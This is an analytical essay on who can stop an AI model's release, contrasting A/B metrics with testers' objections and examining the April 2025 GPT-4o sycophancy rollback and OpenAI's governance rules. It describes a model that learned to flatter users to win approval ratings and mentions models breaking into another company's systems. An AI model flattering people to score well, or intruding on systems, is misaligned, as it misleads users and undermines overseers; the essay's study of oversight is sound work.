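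These managers may have had weak applicants, or the best ones may have turned them down, which the data can't show because they don't include job offers. The researchers therefore looked at applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that estimate is too noisy to mean much. Some individual exceptions may have been wise, but on average the managers would have done better to follow the test more closely.

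Sales forecasters have a better record, at least when they lower a forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied how staff at supply-chain companies adjusted their software's forecasts. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the same research, which covered four companies and more than 60,000 forecasts. Excluding one retailer, whose staff were really estimating how much stock to hold, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Banning upward adjustments and keeping the downward ones would have reduced it by more than 20 points.

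They blame optimism for the upward adjustments, especially enthusiasm picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing. They suggest that large adjustments did better because senior managers may notice a mistake in one, so forecasters tend to make them when they have good information. Many of the small ones seemed meant to show that the forecaster was still doing his job.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a later analysis, was less encouraging. It pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for just over half of products. Downward adjustments, especially large ones, still did well. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

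### How far this carries over to product launches

There is good evidence that companies should trust A/B tests about gains that a short test can measure. It is plausible that they should also trust experts about problems that no metric covers, but the studies of hiring and forecasting lend this little support. Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers who made exceptions were finding people who were better in some way that job tenure didn't capture. They had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that exceptions improved it by any sizable amount.

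The downward adjustments are more promising for people who object to launches. A launch team, like a sales department, wants good news, and a tester who objects pushes against that optimism. But everyone could later compare the forecasts with actual sales, while Acme has no equivalent number for whether its chatbot agrees too readily.

A product tester also has an easier job than a hiring manager in one respect, because she can report what she has seen, while the manager has to predict how long a stranger will stay in a job. When Acme's tester writes that the chatbot agreed with her too readily, she is describing what it did, though her experience could be unrepresentative. She is forecasting only when she says that users will be worse off because of it, and there is no reason to think that she is much better at this than the managers were. Her colleagues should probably take her description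 more seriously than her prediction, and use the description to decide what to measure.

Skill may matter too. Hoffman and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to more complex work, and they cite research in which reviewers' judgment of scientific proposals added information that the numbers didn't contain. The hiring managers they studied generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Experienced testers may get better feedback, but only if someone tells them what happened after launch.

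An objector can be worth listening to even if she is usually wrong. Suppose a month's delay would cost Acme $1 million and a bad launch would cost it $20 million. If a month is long enough to find out whether the tester is right, Acme should wait whenever it thinks the chance that she is right is above 5%. A harm that Acme could quickly notice and reverse would cost much less than $20 million, so the tester would need to be right more often to justify a delay. Delays can also be expensive, as they were with Bing's forgotten headline. If every update attracts an objection, Acme will pay for a delay every time and learn very little about which updates are bad.

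To estimate that chance, Acme would need a record of every objection its testers had raised and how often they were right, including the objections it overruled without anything going wrong. News coverage is a poor substitute because it is more likely to feature warnings that came true than false alarms. Objections that stopped a launch are even harder to judge, since a canceled launch leaves no results to check. Hoffman and colleagues got around a similar problem by following applicants whom managers had first passed over and later hired. Acme could do the same with updates that it held back and later released unchanged, though it may not have many.

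## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: metrics outweighed testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI faced almost the same decision as Acme's head of product. Users preferred a new version of GPT-4o, some experienced testers thought something was wrong with it, and the company had no test that could settle the matter. OpenAI published its account on May 2, a week after the launch. In November, the New York Times published an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, for which it had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The two accounts mostly agree but differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem.

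### How a flattering model won the A/B test

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The result depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how it weights them. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

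Using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because it may come from someone whose idea the chatbot has just praised. To use invented numbers, suppose the main reward signal gives an honest answer 0.2 points more than a flattering one, while the signal from users gives the flattering one 0.5 points more. If the users' signal has half the weight of the main one, the flattering answer scores 0.05 points higher overall, and training makes the model flatter people more. OpenAI believes something like this happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but according to the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy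 in check.

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests on those. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the return rate had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update. Turley got OpenAI to start tracking usage in early 2023, when some colleagues couldn't see why usage mattered.

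HH still had to go through a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH had seemed off to them. Its replies pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users with over-the-top language.

OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried the model responded well, so in practice Model Behavior's vibe check was advisory. Neither account identifies who made the decision or specifies whether the team asked for a delay or could have imposed one.

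### Four days from launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

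By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) published the old and new wording. The old prompt told the model to try to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase hadn't caused the problem and that the new prompt was a stopgap. On Monday, April 28, it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

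ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the short explanation OpenAI published that week. OpenAI released the update, HH, to everyone within about a day instead of slowly in stages, then monitored it for two days. If it had stopped at 5% of users for the weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have had the update, probably enough to produce the same complaints.

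OpenAI decided to withdraw HH after reviewing early usage, internal signals and user feedback. It has published no figure showing that the average user liked HH less than the previous version, and the Times attributes the outcry to ChatGPT's most vocal users. Most people may still have liked HH. If so, the A/B test measured their preferences correctly, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat those preferences as sufficient reason to launch.

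### What the testers said

OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing. Some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both statements could be true. The channel may have been separate from the formal testing, and OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. But OpenAI's account alone suggests a vague unease, while the Times describes a team that had noticed excessive validation, which is more or less sycophancy.

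The company had reason to remember the warning as hard to understand, because it had just embarrassed itself, and the employees who had been overruled had reason to remember it as clear. The employees were also speaking months later, when everyone knew what was wrong with HH. But three people gave the same specific detail, the Slack channel, so it seems likely that the testers had identified the right problem and that the warning had become vaguer by the time it reached whoever approved the launch.

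The accounts also suggest different orders of testing. OpenAI's description of its review process lists expert testing before small A/B tests, while the Times presents the vibe check as the last test before HH went to everyone. If the Times has the order right, Model Behavior was objecting to a version that users had already preferred to rival versions, which would have made the objection harder for the product team to accept.

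### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but hadn't made that research part of the process. Its offline evaluations of behavior generally looked good because they weren't broad or deep enough to catch flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users rather than ordinary ones, such as someone asking for an opinion on a business plan.

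OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, then judged it partly on the same kind of rating in A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would score well on that measure. The tests therefore favored flattery, and the good result wasn't independent evidence that the training had worked.

Choosing the highest-rated of several candidates made the problem worse. Suppose five candidates differ in helpfulness and flattery, and the two traits vary independently and affect users' ratings equally. The top candidate's rating will be, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Helpfulness and flattery contribute equally to that advantage, so the winner will average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on each. The company would see only the higher rating and would probably credit it to helpfulness.

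Testers noticed during the vibe check that something was wrong, and OpenAI says they were picking up on a blind spot in its other tests. But their finding could stop the launch only if the decision-makers accepted it.

### What OpenAI could have known

OpenAI now calls the launch "the wrong call", and some of the evidence for that was available beforehand. The company's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman had some of his deputies investigate. OpenAI also knew that it had just started training the model on users' approval.

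Other parts of the case look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. People used to a chatbot's old tone will often find a new one slightly off. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it hasn't disclosed how many drew similar remarks and turned out fine. Without that record, nobody outside the company can estimate how much weight the testers' doubts deserved. The emails were a warning about ChatGPT in general, and didn't show that HH was worse than the version people already had.

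It is fairly easy to defend launching despite a hunch that might have been wrong, but harder to defend launching without checking it first. The Model Behavior team had described a fault that someone could count, and a week would probably have been enough to compare HH with the current version. OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests. Neither account mentions a deadline that would have made a week's delay a serious problem.

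A quick test for sycophancy might still have been misleading. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company definitely should have had such tests, but he also asks what they would have shown. If the version already in use was sycophantic too, HH might have looked only a little worse by comparison.

### The restored version was also sycophantic

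OpenAI rolled users back to GG, a version it had released in late March. In its May account, the company described GG as having "more balanced responses". But Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the Times reports that GG was one of those updates.

OpenAI didn't go back further, because GG was better at math, science and coding than the versions before it. The rollback was in effect a second, hurried release decision, and the company again accepted some flattery in exchange for measurable gains. That may have been the best choice in late April. But public attention had centered on HH, and people could easily have assumed that the rollback had fixed the problem.

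After OpenAI withdrew the April update and restored the previous version, GPT-4o remained the default model until August. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. It doesn't report which version each person was using. Some of these people might have had a crisis without a chatbot, so we can't tell from these cases how much harm the restored version did. But they make it hard to believe that the problem was limited to the four days of the April update.

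### The promise to block launches

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behavior for each launch and block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give vibe checks more weight, add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

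The central promise doesn't establish who has a veto. OpenAI didn't specify who would decide that a qualitative signal was strong enough to stop a launch, whether Model Behavior could refuse a launch, or who could override a refusal. A company could listen more carefully to testers, launch anyway, and still keep this promise.

TechCrunch reported that OpenAI later moved its Model Behavior team under the head of post-training, the work of improving models after their initial training. This could help the team fix faults earlier. It also means that testers who object to a model's personality may be criticizing work their own boss is responsible for.

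### Sycophancy scores and the Code Orange memo

The clearest evidence that OpenAI acted on its promises came in August 2025 with its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document describing the model's safety tests. OpenAI had scored responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons at more length scored 0.040. In early A/B tests of the standard version, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

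These are large improvements, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If OpenAI used the same scoring method for the published results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what that method scores as flattery.

Some users disliked GPT-5 and missed GPT-4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, as Futurism's *What Obsession?* reported, and on August 15 it announced a warmer GPT-5 that would offer "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question". It added that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. So OpenAI was now testing for sycophancy before changing its chatbot's personality, which it hadn't done in April. But Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that the company hadn't explained how praising people's questions differs from flattering them. The test's score depends on how its designer draws that distinction.

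On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 again to respond better to people in distress. The company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and it estimated that the work reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who could see it. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

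OpenAI could pursue its goal for daily users and still keep its promise to listen to testers, since it could attract users by making ChatGPT more useful. Its spokesperson told the Times that the company looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But HH had also done well on daily returns. And in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people might use a chatbot more, but OpenAI still can't tell from a rise in daily use whether people are better off. The memo also made it harder for testers to object, because anyone who opposed a warmer, more popular model would now be hindering a company goal.

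In early December, Altman went further and declared a "code red". He delayed other projects, including advertising, to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to reports cited by Fortune (2025).

### Launches after Code Orange

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) appeared on November 12, about a month after the Code Orange. It describes GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than the earlier chat model. Neither the addendum nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) contains a sycophancy score, though OpenAI may still run the tests and keep the results private. The cards cover problems such as emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and the handling of conversations about self-harm. These problems are more serious than praise for a bad business plan, but a model could pass the tests for them and still give such praise.

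OpenAI has released several models despite worse results on its offline tests. The table gives the share of responses that broke its policies in deliberately difficult conversations.

| Launch | Test | Previous version | New version | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health | 5.6% | 11.7% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Emotional reliance | 1.4% | 5.5% | Worse, low confidence |
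| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Self-harm | 6.4% | 11.6% | No increase observed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol update, August 2026 | Self-harm, simulated long conversations | 3.3% | 9.9% | No increase observed |

The March figures come from a later rerun reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), and the August figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Neither document has a section on sycophancy among its safety tests.

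OpenAI described the GPT-5.1 Instant results as slight regressions, although failures on the emotional reliance test had nearly quadrupled. There is still a case for launching, because OpenAI built these tests around conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 Instant also did far better than the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant, which had failed 31.2% of the time on emotional reliance and 74.9% on mental health. The August 2026 update was worse than the June version it replaced but better than the May version.

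However, the A/B results only weakly support these decisions. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.1 document that the measurements have wide error bars because harmful responses are very rare and its A/B tests are small, so they could have missed a real increase. For the two self-harm regressions, OpenAI noted that its offline and online tests disagreed and promised to investigate after launch.

OpenAI could have blocked these launches under its promise, because an offline test is a proxy measurement. The promise didn't require it to block every model that did worse on some test, and its judgment may have been right each time. But in March and August 2026 it again released a model after reassuring A/B results, despite other evidence that something had got worse.

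OpenAI has added blocking tests for other kinds of misbehavior. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these after a security incident and because the model was so good at hacking, reasons that had little to do with the fault in HH.

OpenAI has kept its promise to be more open, since outsiders know about these regressions only because it published them. But system cards describe the models OpenAI released, so they can't show how many launches it blocked. They also report test scores rather than testers' objections, so they wouldn't show whether OpenAI has launched another model since April 2025 that Model Behavior said felt off.

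## Who can stop a release under AI companies' published rules

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches based on qualitative signals but didn't say who could do so. For rarer and much larger dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, the company's published rules specify who decides. The chief executive makes the release decision, a group of safety leaders advises him, and a committee of directors can halt a release he wants. These rules mostly concern catastrophes, so a chatbot that flatters its users might never come before either body.

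OpenAI's arrangements aren't necessarily typical. Other developers have their own, such as Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. Anthropic and Meta have published safety policies too. OpenAI says Meta's policy informed some of its criteria, and two of the reports that OpenAI's staff must write correspond to reports in Anthropic's policy.

### The chief executive decides

The main rules, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cover models that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three kinds of capability most closely: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). For each, it sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model with High capability could help someone with basic training create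 a known biological threat, while a model with Critical capability could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

Suppose Acme adopts these rules and trains a model that is unusually good at biology. Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. They put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of safety leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as red teaming by experts or laboratory trials.

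If the model reaches High, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, and the evidence that those protections work. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the protections, or find the protections inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

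The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The framework requires a High model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. The chief executive can reject the group's opinion on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and his job includes "accepting any residual risks." Acme's chief executive can therefore release a model whose safeguards the group finds inadequate if he thinks they are good enough.

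OpenAI adds that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", because leadership can make decisions without its participation. On paper, that makes the group weaker than Acme's policy team, whose comments Acme must have before a launch form can go forward. A reasonable argument for the clause is that without it, advisers could block a release by failing to meet, a veto nobody meant to give them. But OpenAI could also have prevented that with a deadline, for example by giving the group a week to respond and letting the chief executive go ahead if it didn't.

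The chief executive or his delegate also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI wants to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, and short terms may well help with that. But they also make members depend each year on the chief executive, whom they may have to contradict. If he finds a member too cautious, he can let her term end instead of dismissing her.

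The group makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. These powers matter because the framework gives the group no role in releases that fall outside it.

If the chief executive overrode the group, people inside OpenAI could find out. The company has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of its recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information. Employees can also report suspected violations. OpenAI tells the public the scope of the tests, their results and its reasons for releasing the model, but it doesn't have to include the group's advice.

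As with releases, the group recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive decides. The framework already lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

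### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI is revising the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which the company published on August 18, gave two reasons for a broader approach. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated back to 2023.

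The 2025 version was still in use two weeks later. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the framework's Critical threshold. That same month, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that monitor OpenAI's restructuring, reported that the company hadn't updated the framework since April 2025. The framework still described a corporate structure that OpenAI had changed in October 2025.

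The rules were also incomplete at the Critical threshold. For Critical cybersecurity capability, the framework tells OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI announced stricter controls for the model, but it set them outside the framework, while it was already dealing with the danger. Not For Private Gain calls these measures improvised, which seems fair, though improvised controls may still be good.

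The August announcement contains a different kind of stopping rule, which covers training and testing rather than release. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They don't have to persuade the chief executive first, whereas doubts under the release rules lead to a recommendation to him.

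### A committee that can halt a release

Under OpenAI's framework, the board can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review his decisions and require information from him. Two months before publishing the framework, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as having a stronger power, to "delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

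The clearest statement of the committee's power is in OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later controlled a for-profit business. In 2025 it wanted to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public mission. The two states' attorneys general reviewed the plan because they supervise nonprofits on the public's behalf. OpenAI made a series of commitments, and the attorneys general agreed not to object.

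The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the committee at the nonprofit instead of moving it to the new company. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It can therefore stop the release of a model that has passed every test in the framework and has the support of the Safety Advisory Group and the approval of the chief executive.

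OpenAI also agreed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the nonprofit and the company. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power to halt releases and the same restriction on directors.

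The memorandum gives the chief executive no way to override this veto. The nonprofit's board gave the committee its authority in a written resolution in 2024 and could presumably change that authority, but it would have to notify California's attorney general before any material change. California has no express right to refuse such a change, but it can take a dispute over the agreement to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's written consent. The chief executive can amend the framework much more easily.

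### How independent the committee is

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was more skeptical, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has since provided some evidence, testifying in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays.

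Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. According to Not For Private Gain, every other director of the nonprofit was also a director of the company as of September 2026. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director who served only the nonprofit.

This overlap weakens the committee's independence, though perhaps less than it first appears to. Company directors must also put the mission first on safety questions, so in theory someone who sits on both boards should reach the same decision in either role. In practice, a director who has just reviewed revenue forecasts may find it hard to set them aside, and nobody can easily check whether they influenced her vote.

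The committee's bigger problem is probably a lack of information. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company. It also isn't publicly known whether the committee had heard about the security failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority, but managers may have much of the real authority because they know what is happening inside the company.

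Suppose Acme has a committee like this, and it meets on Tuesday to consider a model due out on Thursday. The directors read twelve pages from the safety staff, who report to the chief executive. They can stop the release, but they know only about the problems the staff chose to include. They could ask for more data, which would delay the launch, but they would need some reason to suspect that something was missing before they could ask a useful question.

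Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked in court whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". His answer suggests that he doesn't expect the nonprofit to investigate models itself, though he was answering a question about research and did not deny the committee's power.

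### What California and European law add

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework.

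Under its newer rules, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds protections that reduce the risk enough. The rules don't create a new decision-maker for releases and refer readers to the Preparedness Framework for details, so the decision stays with the chief executive. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for European purposes, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they could hold back a European release.

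The newer document matters mainly because breaking it can be illegal. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties under SB 53 could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. But Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, considers the law's requirements very low. He said a company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice and be honest about following it. A company can also change its plan.

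A company in that position has a reason to promise less, because each promise could later cost it money. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has done this, calling its newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. For example, the newer framework drops the requirement to halt development at Critical capability. The older framework also commits OpenAI to work with outside evaluators if they are available and OpenAI decides that a model needs deeper testing. The newer one says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside advice.

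The newer document is stricter in some ways, since it has a lower bar for harm and includes manipulation. OpenAI (2026) also says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. But if OpenAI broke a promise that appeared only in the older framework, California would have a harder time penalizing the company for departing from its legal plan.

### Why flattery falls outside these rules

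None of these procedures was designed for an update like HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o. The Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but it covers incremental updates only in certain cases, such as when capability increases much more than expected. HH mostly changed the chatbot's personality, so the Safety Advisory Group would have had no reason to review it unless someone had thought it might help people build weapons or write malware.

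OpenAI could in principle add flattery or emotional reliance to the capabilities it tracks. A new entry has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
2. OpenAI can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe, as the company defines it.
4. The harm is new, in the sense that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
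5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Suppose an update gravely harmed one in every 100,000 users, a made-up rate. With 500 million weekly users, that would be 5,000 people, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI now has tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance, so it could argue that the risk is measurable. People would disagree about whether the harm is new. The fifth criterion is the hardest to meet, because such harm builds up over weeks of conversation and OpenAI can roll back the update.

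The fifth criterion makes sense because it saves the heaviest review for harms that a rollback can't undo, such as someone using a model's advice to release a pathogen. But a company can roll back an update only after it notices the harm. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI kept another sycophantic version in use for months.

In 2025, OpenAI removed a related risk, persuasion, from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse. The framework mentions emotional well-being among the subjects that OpenAI continues to study elsewhere, but it does not make releases depend on that research.

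The May 2026 rules cover harmful manipulation again, but the category doesn't clearly include flattery. OpenAI defines it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives examples such as election interference. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan because users like praise isn't obviously acting strategically. OpenAI also calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. So even if flattery counted, these rules would be more likely to lead to a rollback than to a blocked launch.

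The emphasis on single incidents is also a poor fit for harms spread across many users. An attack that killed 60 people with a model's material help would clearly meet the 50-death criterion, but the deaths of 60 people in different cities, each after months of conversations with a chatbot, might not. OpenAI's definition uses the word "includes" for single incidents, so the company could choose to treat the second case as a serious risk as well.

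That leaves tone, flattery and emotional reliance to ordinary product review. Only the Safety and Security Committee might be able to block a release over these problems, because it can halt one that the risk thresholds would permit. In the California agreement, OpenAI commits to keep reducing risks "to teens and others", but that paragraph doesn't mention stopping releases.

The committee's power to veto a flattering chatbot depends on what "safety and security" means. OpenAI hasn't publicly defined the phrase, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to publish the contract that sets out the committee's approval right. A narrow reading would cover only weapons, hacking and loss of control, while a broader one would also cover a chatbot that worsens people's delusions. The broader reading is closer to how people talk about cars and medicines, where an injury to one customer counts as a safety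 matter, but a company about to launch would have an incentive to prefer the narrow one.

Even on the broader reading, someone would have to tell the committee. The tester at Acme who thinks the chatbot agrees too readily can write to the model team, but under rules like OpenAI's, her warning wouldn't reach the directors in any document. The Capabilities Report covers dangerous capabilities, and her update wouldn't require one.

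### Judgment can clear a model as well as stop it

These procedures rely on judgment as well as scores. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it considers the scores but also uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Experts can therefore conclude that a model is more or less dangerous than its scores suggest.

OpenAI used its judgment to apply its rules more strictly to Astra. In August 2026, it wrote that preliminary results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, and it tightened security before reaching a firm answer on September 1, after more tests. OpenAI says it has also treated other models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't show that they hadn't. It says it did this "out of an abundance of caution", which is weaker than a rule that it must always do so.

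Judgment can also favor a release. OpenAI's automated tests measure stand-ins for dangerous abilities, and the company warns that a high score doesn't prove that a model has reached a threshold. A model might answer exam questions about viruses well and still be little help in a laboratory. If scores are worrying, the Safety Advisory Group can ask experts to investigate, who may find that the danger isn't real, much as Google DeepMind's reviewers did with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

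Letting experts question a test result can be sensible, since a test that nobody may question will sometimes block a harmless model. But it means that companies already accept unmeasured opinion as a reason to release. An expert who says "I've looked at these answers and they wouldn't help a terrorist" is relying on experience, much as a tester does when she says the chatbot feels off. The written procedure for dangerous capabilities provides for the expert's opinion, while the tester's counts only if the people running the launch take it seriously.

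People who want to launch will also find it easier to believe good news. The members of the Safety Advisory Group work for the company and are appointed by its leadership. They may consult independent experts but don't have to. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Outside evaluators are less likely to share the launch team's hopes, but evaluating a model does not by itself give them the authority to hold it back.

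The table compares the people and bodies with a role in OpenAI's releases.

| Who | Membership | Power over a release | Who can reverse the decision | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Safety leaders whom the chief executive or his delegate appoints for one year | Recommends | Chief executive or delegate | Severe harm, mainly from biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
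| Chief executive | Himself or a person he designates | Decides | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt the release | The same risks under the Preparedness Framework |
| Safety and Security Committee | Nonprofit directors, with a chair who may not sit on the company's board | Can halt, even when risk thresholds permit release | Nobody named, though the nonprofit's board could presumably change its powers after notifying California | "Safety and security", which OpenAI hasn't publicly defined |
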